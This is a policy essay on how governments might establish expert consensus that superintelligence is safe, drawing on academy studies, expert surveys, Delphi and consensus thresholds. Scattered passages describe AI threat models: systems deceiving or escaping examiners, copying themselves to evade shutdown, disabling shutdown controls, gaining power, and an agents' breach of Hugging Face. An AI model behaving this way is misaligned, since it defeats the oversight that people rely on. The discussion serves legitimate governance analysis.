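The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) shows how much evidence the academies gather before they call a technology as safe as its alternative. The study's committee had 20 members, heard 80 speakers and received more than 700 comments and documents. It used four kinds of evidence to compare foods from engineered crops then on sale with their conventional equivalents, and found nothing to suggest a higher risk to health.

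| Evidence | What the committee found | Closest equivalent for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical composition | Differences from ordinary crops fell within the natural range | Interpretability, but with no natural range for comparison |
| Animal feeding tests | No harm across a large group of studies | Tests on weaker systems |
| Livestock records from before and after the crops arrived | No ill effects | Records of how weaker systems behave in use |
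| Disease rates in different countries | No sign of a link with eating the crops | None while a ban lasts |

The committee compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the mid-1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where few people had. Cancer rates followed generally similar patterns in both regions, as did autism diagnoses in American and British children. This evidence was valuable, but it existed only because millions of people had eaten the crops for two decades before the committee met.

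The committee acknowledged that many feeding studies were too small to detect real differences and that subtle or slow effects might have escaped notice. Almost all the evidence concerned two traits, resistance to insects and to herbicides, so the committee refused to generalise about genetic engineering as a whole. An equally strict committee on superintelligence would not extend its findings on one control method, tested on one family of models, to other designs.

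Expert bodies have disagreed about whether the herbicide glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, and the European Food Safety Authority then judged it unlikely to cause cancer in people. They disagreed partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the food authority asks whether it is likely to at the doses people are exposed to. Two competent panels could contradict each other about superintelligence in the same way, if one judged the system alone and the other judged it with its safeguards.

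Critics objected to the committee's ties to industry. In *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, Krimsky and Schwab (2017) searched patents, papers and CVs, and reported that six of the 20 members had financial conflicts that the academies had not disclosed. Five had received research money from companies, and five held or had applied for patents. All these interests favoured engineered crops. The six also supplied all the committee's expertise in several key subjects, including plant biotechnology and weed science. Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the academies up to $5 million.

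The National Academies (2017) called the charge "unfair and disingenuous" and said every member had complied with their conflict-of-interest policy. Some of the dispute was about definitions. Krimsky and Schwab counted ties from the previous three years and shareholdings of any size, while the academies counted only current interests and shareholdings above $10,000. But Krimsky and Schwab thought five of the six would have failed the academies' test too. The critics were not neutral either, since Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against engineered crops.

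Krimsky and Schwab did not show that any finding was wrong, and the evidence in the table doesn't depend on who compiled the report. A verdict on superintelligence would be more vulnerable to this kind of criticism, because it would depend much more on the members' judgement. Two months after the criticism, the academies began printing members' conflicts of interest in the reports themselves, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*.

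### Conditions for editing embryos

In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists widely condemned him, and the American academies of sciences and medicine and the Royal Society convened a commission to set out what anyone should have to show before trying this again. According to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020), the commission had 18 members from 10 countries.

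In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the commission recommended that nobody attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless and until it has been clearly established" that scientists can make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones. It added that no one had yet met this standard. The wording is close to the Statement's, but it requires a fact and not a state of opinion, and the commission listed the evidence that would establish it. Researchers would have to study a substantial number of edited human embryos and show that they could produce and select ones with:

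- the intended edit, and no other change at the same place in the DNA;
- no more new mutations elsewhere than comparable unedited embryos have;
- no mixture of edited and unedited cells;
- no more chromosome errors than embryos from ordinary fertility treatment.

Researchers can check all of this in a dish, before anyone becomes pregnant. A superintelligence has no equivalent stage, since a finished system might already be able to deceive its examiners or escape from them. Examiners would also have no ordinary, harmless version to compare it with. The commission accepted that even the best laboratory evidence would leave doubts that only use in people could settle, so it wanted very strict standards and follow-up of the children into adulthood.

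*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) sorted possible uses into six categories and concluded that a responsible route to clinical use could be described only for couples all of whose children would inherit a serious single-gene disease, and for a very small number of similar cases. The ozone treaty's exemptions are also decided use by use.

The commission separated assessment from decision. It wanted an international scientific panel to check whether researchers had met the requirements, and each country to then decide for itself. It still had trouble keeping to the science. In *Genome-Edited Babies*, the Center for Genetics and Society complained that the commission had devoted its last chapter and four of its 11 recommendations to governance, although its task was limited to issues closely tied to research and clinical practice.

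The academies' condition on public opinion also became weaker over time. In 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies hosted a summit on gene editing in Washington. Its organisers called clinical use irresponsible until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Five years later the commission recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decides, which can take place without producing agreement, although it also wrote elsewhere of the need for public approval. Legislators who want a lifting condition to survive should put it in the law rather than leave its wording to successive committees.

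### A Warnock committee for superintelligence

If academies won't make value judgements, someone else has to decide what "safely" requires. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Baroness Harding proposed following the example of the Warnock committee, which advised the British government on embryo research in the 1980s. Lord Hunt reported her argument to the Lords three days later (Hansard). The committee recommended that scientists not grow human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when, in Harding's account, nobody could keep one alive for more than two. She argued that settling the moral question early had given Britain a scientific advantage.

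Lord Tarassenko, who thinks a moratorium would be unenforceable, preferred Harding's idea. He suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, could host a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and consult experts with views as different as Hinton's and LeCun's. Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it. The minister made no commitment.

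Harding's version simplifies the history. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, four years before the committee first met, and scientists had grown embryos for about five days by 1971. But the committee did set its 14-day limit long before researchers approached it in 2016.

The Warnock committee's 16 members did not reach a consensus either. Three signed a dissent against all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. Parliament largely followed the majority in 1990, when it made the 14-day limit law and set up a licensing authority to enforce it. Legislators can therefore settle a disputed moral question on the advice of a divided committee if they don't require agreement in advance.

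The 14-day limit on embryo research worked partly because an inspector can count days, and nobody has an equally simple measure of how close a system is to superintelligence. For 30 years the limit also barely restricted scientists, who could not yet grow embryos that long. Once they could grow them for nearly two weeks, some pressed for longer, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research past 14 days from its list of prohibited work. A commission on superintelligence would face that pressure from the start, because several companies already want to build one. It could usefully recommend how much risk the public should bear, and for what benefit, but it could not tell whether a control method works.

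### Trusting an academy with the answer

The National Academies' great advantage is that the government can pay for a study without controlling its conclusions. A 1997 law protects their committees from official control, and the academies have recently used this freedom. In September 2025 a 16-member panel reaffirmed that greenhouse gas emissions endanger public health while the Trump administration was trying to revoke the government's finding that they do, as E&E News reported in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*.

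The academies paid for that study themselves. Federal agencies sponsor most of the others, and the academies say that this work will change with federal priorities. An administration that wanted to end a ban could decline to ask the question, or could ask a narrower one. Congress could prevent this by setting the study's question, date and funding in the law that imposed the ban.

A study usually takes six months to two years, so its findings are hard to keep current. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biological weapons. The academies published it in March 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The committee found that existing AI tools could help design toxins but could not design a new virus. Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed working viruses that infect bacteria,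 though the researchers had started from a known virus. The climate panel took only about six weeks, but it was updating a conclusion that scientists had been testing for decades.

Finding the right members would also be difficult. Academies elect people for past achievements. Outsiders can sit on committees, but the people who know the most advanced AI systems mostly work for the companies that build them. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, COI, and Independence*, a member has a conflict of interest if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their finances. Almost any AI company employee with shares would have one. The academies can make an exception for an unavoidable conflict if they disclose it. They could instead hear company researchers as witnesses and leave the verdict to people with nothing to gain, but those people would need access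 to the models the witnesses describe.

Beijing has little reason to accept even a fully independent American committee's word that a Californian company's superintelligence is safe, and Washington would have the same doubts about the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A joint commission like the one on embryos would be more persuasive. The American, British and Chinese academies worked together on the 2015 summit, but they only had to agree on a reason to wait, which is easier for rivals than agreeing that something is safe.

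The National Academies do not revise past reports when the science changes, though they may begin a new study. If a government relied on a report to lift a ban, the permission should expire after a fixed period unless a new committee reviewed the evidence.

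## What expert surveys and structured elicitation can show

A committee of 20 can study the evidence closely, but its report doesn't show whether the rest of the profession agrees. Surveys reach thousands of researchers, though most answer quickly and without giving reasons. Structured elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements, takes more of each expert's time, so it usually involves fewer people.

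### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each time, the team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. It kept the questions almost identical over the first three rounds, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

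| Survey | Replies analysed | Response rate | Median chance of an outcome like human extinction | Even chance that machines beat people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | by 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | by 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | by 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | by 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a question in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of the last.

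The 2024 figure comes from a different question, about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and a minority of very high answers raised the average to 18%. A quarter of respondents gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account.

People often shorten the question when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher, an author of the MIRI draft treaty, described the result as a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all" in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a programme on TVW, Washington state's public affairs channel. A survey respondent who expects people to survive but lose all power over their future could have given the same 10%.

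Wording also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the disempowerment question. The median was 5% when the question mentioned only future AI advances, and 10% when it named human inability to control AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could bring about the outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Different people saw each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts argues in a reply to critics that similar answers to four differently worded questions make the finding robust. Those answers do support the view that typical researchers put the chance at several per cent, but a government with a risk threshold far below 1% would need a much more precise method.

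The effect on dates is larger. In 2024, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. The researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Most of these questions concern danger, but the Statement's clause requires agreement about safety. The closest match is a 2023 question that described Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 57% of respondents thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI. This is evidence that researchers did not think the problem was solved, but it doesn't show what would convince them that it was.

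About 90% of the people invited in 2024 never replied. If all of them had given lower estimates than the typical respondent, the share giving at least 10% would be about 5%, and if all had given higher ones, it would be about 95%. Neither is plausible, but the result depends heavily on assuming that those who replied resemble those who didn't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, which is reassuring, though within each group people worried about AI might still have been more likely to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The answers are also two years old and predate the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

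### Asking scientists about a ban

The survey question closest to the Statement appears in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. Of 475 respondents, 70% opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, until people had full control of it. The question's condition is stricter than the Statement's, and it applies to a less capable kind of system and to research as well as development. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly. Many opponents of a halt evidently accepted some conditions.

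Opinion may have shifted since then. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently from the same survey. The sample was small and not random, so either figure could easily be ten points out. About 6%, or six people, said superintelligence already exists. If asked whether people could control a superintelligence, those six would presumably have a different system in mind from the other respondents.

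The poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement included a question about the lifting condition itself. No comparable survey of scientists seems to exist, though Finke has proposed one. He expects experts to converge in their views as the risks become more apparent, with dialogue among them speeding this up.

### What months of debate changed

The best test of whether dialogue helps was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams for several months, with prizes for accurate predictions and persuasive arguments.

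The AI experts' final median estimate was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Excluding the few who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks reading about and discussing the subject. The worried group's median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups gave about 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was evidently about timing. Sceptics who think the danger is centuries away might say that a ban could safely end now, although they agree with the worried group about the eventual difficulty.

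Some of the 2022 forecasts have also come due. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found little relation between people's accuracy on these near-term questions and their views of the long-run risk, so the results did not settle which side to believe about extinction.

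The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. In May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers.

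| Assumed progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Of the two scenarios, the rapid one is closer to superintelligence. However, some forecasters gave low estimates because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed so many people. A government that cited those estimates as a reason to drop its rules would remove part of the reason they were low.

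Question wording has also caused problems for the panel. The institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid. Someone certain that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Anyone polling scientists about a ban could make the same mistake by asking whether most experts agree that a method is safe. The answers would show what scientists think their colleagues believe, and those colleagues may all be repeating the same rumour.

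### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep prominent people from dominating a group. Each expert gives an estimate anonymously. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts can revise their estimates. After two or three rounds, the organisers report the group's answer and how much the experts still disagree.

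*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks, run in late 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. They judged that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work, calls such risks far above standard limits on what is tolerable.

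That differs greatly from the forecasting panel's 1% for a catastrophe by 2030, even assuming rapid progress, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the Delphi study counted more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The forecasting panel's definition required more than 800 million deaths. Neither study included a question about whether people could control a superintelligence.

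Delphi suits the consensus condition because nobody has to disagree with a famous colleague in public, and because the organisers can see whose mind the arguments changed. However, experts may move towards the group's middle answer without being persuaded, and people who disagree may drop out. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 214 of the 272 experts finished. Suppose that in a study of that size 190 people (70%) agreed with a statement at the start, and that 40 of the 58 who left had disagreed. Agreement among those who remained would be 80%, even if nobody had changed their mind. Organisers should therefore publish how the people who left had answered.

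### Weights for a good record

Delphi organisers usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well. In 2019 climate scientists used it to estimate how much the polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, a question on which the IPCC had struggled to agree.

Before the real question, each expert answers some "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know and the expert doesn't. For each one the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between low and middle 45%, between middle and high 45%, and above the high value 5%. The organisers then calculate two scores:

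- Calibration measures how well the truth fits that pattern. It is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would miss the pattern by at least this much through bad luck.
- Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad reference range.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if calibration falls below a chosen minimum. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. Five true answers fall in the lower half of Anna's ranges and five in the upper half. Ben's ranges are narrower, but three true answers fall below them, two in the lower half, two in the upper half and three above.

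| | Calibration | Information | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 99.3% |
| Ben | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.7% |

(Anna's calibration is about 55%, the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × 10 × ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 2.1.) Ben has almost no influence on the result because six of his ten ranges missed the true value, though he sounds more precise and might well have been more persuasive in a meeting.

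Seed questions need to have known answers and resemble the real question, but no question about controlling a superintelligence has a known answer. Questions about next year's AI benchmarks are easy to write, but the results of the 2022 tournament suggest that skill at answering them is a poor guide to who is right about extinction. Seed questions also do not test whether experts can estimate very small probabilities. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer 90% of the time could still have no idea whether the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

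Unpublished control experiments would probably provide the best seed questions. Organisers could ask whether a monitoring method that works on today's models will catch the same kinds of misbehaviour in the next model, then wait for the result. This would favour experts who can extrapolate one step up in capability, a relevant skill, but a superintelligence may be many steps away. Employees of the company that ran the experiments would have to skip those questions.

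### One statement, thousands of scientists

The Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus at Durham University in England, led by the philosopher of science Peter Vickers, works at the opposite extreme from Cooke. It asks thousands of scientists to rate a single statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

In a trial in June 2023, Vickers and his colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to the statement that science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 replies, a 34% response rate, more than three times that of AI Impacts' latest survey. It probably helped that the invitation came from someone at the scientist's own institution and that answering took about ten seconds. The team could repeat such a poll every year to see whether agreement was growing.

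A Durham poll works best on a question that specialists have already settled, because it shows whether other scientists accept their answer. A geologist asked about COVID-19 can rely on an enormous published record, but one asked about controlling superintelligence would mostly be relying on the news and could not read a safety case in the ten seconds it takes to respond. A government could use the poll to check for "broad" agreement after specialists had examined the evidence, but it would be a poor substitute for that examination.

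### Who counts as an expert

Survey results can depend largely on which experts are asked. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risks gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave 10% with no time limit, and superforecasters in 2022 gave 0.38% for extinction alone. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large.

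People who choose to study a danger usually think it is serious. The campaign group Palisade Research recently published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. But the interviewers recruited people through their own contacts and admit that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

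Counting anyone who publishes on AI causes the reverse problem, because someone who trains networks to read X-rays may never have thought about controlling a system smarter than themselves. Only 21% of the 111 AI experts in Severin Field's 2025 survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and avoid being shut down. The respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas, but the survey cannot show whether knowing more makes people worry or worrying makes them read more. Organisers who admitted only people familiar with the arguments would therefore probably get a more cautious verdict, which a company could plausibly call biased.

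One solution is to define expertise separately for each question. Researchers who have built control methods or tried to break them, including any who think the danger is exaggerated, are the best judges of whether a method works. People who study companies, inspection and arms control are better suited to judge whether developers will use it properly. The superforecasters could also help with that second question, because they have a track record on questions about human institutions. Organisers should publish the membership rules before anyone votes, because after a close result each side would want to exclude a different group.

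### A statement that could mislead

Pollsters who took the Statement's clause literally might ask scientists to agree or disagree with this sentence:

> If governments lifted the ban, developers would build superintelligence safely, and people would remain able to control it.

If 100 experts each thought there was a 90% chance that the sentence was true, all of them would probably tick "agree", and the pollsters would report unanimous support for a project that every respondent thought had a 10% chance of going wrong. Durham's phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" would help, since a 10% chance of disaster is a reasonable doubt, but experts could still disagree about whether a 0.1% chance is.

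The sentence also combines safety and controllability, so a scientist who expected only one of them would have to disagree, and the result would not show why. Someone who thinks nobody will build superintelligence for a century might agree because they see nothing to worry about, or might decline to answer.

The way pollsters report people who decline to give a view can greatly change how a survey's result looks. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, the answers ranged from very low to 60–80%, and some said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. If 300 of 1,000 scientists agreed with the sentence about lifting the ban, 50 disagreed and 650 said they couldn't judge, a company could truthfully announce that 86% of those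 with an opinion agreed, and a campaigner that 70% of scientists had declined to endorse the project.

A better survey would name a method, a kind of system and a risk threshold that a legislature had already set. It would ask the technical experts how likely the method is to keep risk below the threshold, and the other group how likely developers are to use it properly. Rules would still be needed for combining the answers and for how much agreement to require. But if the technical experts were confident and the others were not, a government would know to fund inspectors before more alignment research.

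## How much agreement is enough and what to do with dissent

Even after asking the right experts the right question, a government would still need to know how many of them had to agree. The best-known benchmark is the 97% consensus on human-caused global warming, which is a percentage of papers, not scientists. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) sorted the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers from 1991 to 2011. Of these, 66.4% expressed no position on whether people cause global warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. Excluding the abstracts that expressed no position, 97.1% endorsed it.

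According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, the sorters were Cook and 11 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial. They had an obvious view of their own, so asking the papers' authors to rate their work too was a good precaution, and those ratings showed 97.2% agreement.

In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) examined a random 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012, found four sceptical ones, and concluded that the consensus exceeded 99%. Much of the increase over Cook and colleagues' figure comes from the method, because Lynas and colleagues measured the sceptics against all papers, including those that took no position. By the same method, Cook and colleagues would have reported about 99.3%. Reporting endorsements as a share of all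 papers would have given them 33%.

It would be a mistake to count silence as agreement that superintelligence is safe, because a researcher who has written nothing about controlling a superintelligence has probably never studied the question. Counting silence as agreement is reasonable in climate science, where authors rarely restate what everyone in the field accepts.

Peter Vickers, whose institute ran the poll on COVID-19, proposes a threshold based on the share of scientists who agree, not on published papers. *What is future-proof science?* defines a claim as future-proof if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a "scientific fact". Vickers says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned, despite enormous opportunity for that to happen. Claims about a new control method would not have had that opportunity. Few scientists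 would call any forecast a fact, so the claim that superintelligence "will be done safely" could hardly pass. A narrower claim might pass, for example that a particular method stops today's models from disabling their own shutdown controls.

In a small group, a percentage threshold also lets a few dissenters block a decision. On the 40-member UN panel, a 95% rule would allow two dissenters, and on a 20-member academy committee it would allow one. A committee of 11 would need all 11 votes, so every member would have a veto.

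### Agreement as a sign of knowledge

People can agree for bad reasons. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about 30 years that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, but the usual cause was a bacterium. *When is consensus knowledge based?*, by the philosopher Boaz Miller, gives several unrelated reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients kept taking than they would have from one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

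Miller argues that agreement is good evidence for a claim only when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He sets three conditions:

- Shared standards mean that the experts understand the claim in the same way and accept the same kinds of evidence.
- Independent lines of evidence mean that different methods all appear to support the claim, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary results.
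- Social diversity means that the experts who agree differ in background, employer and financial interests.

A group can meet each condition to varying degrees, so Miller sets no threshold. But a legislature could check the conditions without understanding neural networks, which makes them a useful addition to a required percentage of agreement.

Requiring shared standards rules out agreement in which people accept the same words but read them differently. Miller's example is a 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed on "reproductive rights" and similar terms but left their meaning flexible. People could agree on "safely and controllably" in the same way unless someone defined it first.

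Independent evidence about a control method might come from red-teaming, interpretability and formal proofs. These have different weaknesses, so if all three supported the method, a single technical error would be unlikely to explain their agreement. They would be less independent, though, if one licensed project had produced all three.

Miller uses an imaginary case to show why varied evidence is not enough. Suppose several kinds of study agree that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and you then learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence hasn't changed, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim does. A consensus on superintelligence would therefore be much more persuasive if it included people who had no stake in the project and people who had expected it to fail.

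Experts can also claim to agree when they don't. In 1956, geneticists writing a report for the U.S. National Academy of Sciences hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation. They feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. Experts on superintelligence might feel both pressures, which is another reason to collect their estimates privately before they draft anything together.

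Unanimity should arouse some suspicion. If 100 experts each had an independent 95% chance of accepting a well-supported claim, all 100 would accept it only about 0.6% of the time, while more than 90 would accept it about 97% of the time.

### Ninety experts against ten

Even when experts are diverse and independent, a large majority can obscure a serious risk. Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that a proposed project will end in catastrophe. Ninety say 0.1% and ten say 20%. A pollster could truthfully report that 90% of experts put the risk at 0.1%, but whether the project meets a 1% risk limit depends on how the government combines the estimates.

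| Way of combining the answers | Combined risk | Under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.1% | Passes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | Passes |
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 2.1% | Fails |

The arithmetic mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%, and the ten worried experts account for about 96% of it. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), which are about 0.001 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority. The hundredth root of the product of all 100 odds is 0.001^0.9 × 0.25^0.1 ≈ 0.0017, or a probability of about 0.17%.

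Each method suits a different view of why the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean makes sense if every expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, because there is then a one in ten chance that the risk is 20%. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if everyone is reading the same evidence with random error, because an estimate ten times too high should then cancel one ten times too low. The median does not depend on how worried the minority is, so it would still be 0.1% if the ten were certain of catastrophe.

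The methods can also be manipulated in different ways. With the arithmetic mean, one expert in 100 who answered 100% would alone push the result over the 1% limit. With the geometric mean of odds, if ten of the ninety changed their answer to one in a trillion, the combined risk would fall from 0.17% to about 0.02%. A government would therefore have to publish the rule before the experts answered, and ask them for reasons so that others could challenge an extreme answer.

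The arithmetic mean is the safest of these for deciding whether to lift a ban, because it is the only one that gives much weight to the possibility that the minority is right. But no regulator would knowingly accept a 2% chance of killing everyone, so it is more useful to find out why the ten disagree. They might think, for example, that the shutdown method fails if a system can copy itself to another data centre. Researchers could test that on weaker systems while the ban stayed in force, and the results would give either the ten reason to lower their estimates or the ninety reason to raise theirs.

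*Deliberation and disagreement* argues that consensus is a good goal when a group is solving a problem, but generally a poor reason to stop deliberating when the group is making a prediction. Experts can check whether a monitoring method catches a deliberately planted flaw, so that question is a problem to solve. Whether companies will build superintelligence safely is a prediction. A law could treat the two kinds of question separately, requiring broad agreement on the first and publication of the full spread of individual forecasts on the second.

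### What a dissenter can do

Some philosophers doubt that scientists should aim for agreement. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, points to many cases of scientific progress without it. As Miller summarises her view, scientists should divide among rival theories in proportion to each theory's success, so a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the success, which is rare. Solomon's argument is about how a profession should divide its research effort. A government can follow her advice by continuing to fund the dissenters, but it still has to decide whether to lift the ban.

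Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, are more helpful to that government. They argue that demanding near-unanimity harms scientific discussion, and that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when there is a minority that the others can't dismiss. They recommend a kind of "joint acceptance", in which members agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's position even if some privately doubt it. This would be a good way to approve a panel's report, but it is weak evidence that superintelligence is safe, since a reader could not tell how many members believed the conclusion. The panel would also need to publish individual estimates.

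A veto gives dissenters the most power but leaves the decision to the most pessimistic expert. It can also weaken the consensus statement, because the majority will bargain with the last objector until the wording is vague enough for everyone. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) calls the result a "lowest common denominator" and gives the IPCC's omission of some ice-sheet changes as an example.

Dang proposes that scientists who can't agree publish a minority report beside the majority's. She compares this to the U.S. Supreme Court, where Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found that a strong dissent made the majority opinion's author sharpen it. The method takes little effort, but experts may be reluctant to use it. From 1977 to 2013, the U.S. National Institutes of Health convened panels on disputed medical questions and allowed minority opinions. The panels issued more than 160 reports, but minority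 reports appeared only three times.

The option to publish dissent can be useful even if nobody uses it. The Many Smiles Collaboration, a group of 21 laboratories testing whether facial expressions affect emotions, included both supporters and critics of the theory and agreed in advance to publish any substantial dissent. Their disagreements were small enough to describe in the main paper, but the organisers reported that the plan had reassured participants.

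A government can ignore a minority report, but this would be harder if the certifying body had to answer each objection before issuing a certificate. The ten experts could then delay the project until somebody had dealt with the copying problem, but they could not stop it forever by refusing to be satisfied. Somebody other than the project's supporters would have to judge whether the answer was adequate. The main drawback is the time required. If opponents filed 500 objections and each took a specialist two weeks, the answers would take about 20 years of work. The body could reduce this by grouping duplicates and accepting only objections that named a particular claim in the safety case and explained how it might fail.

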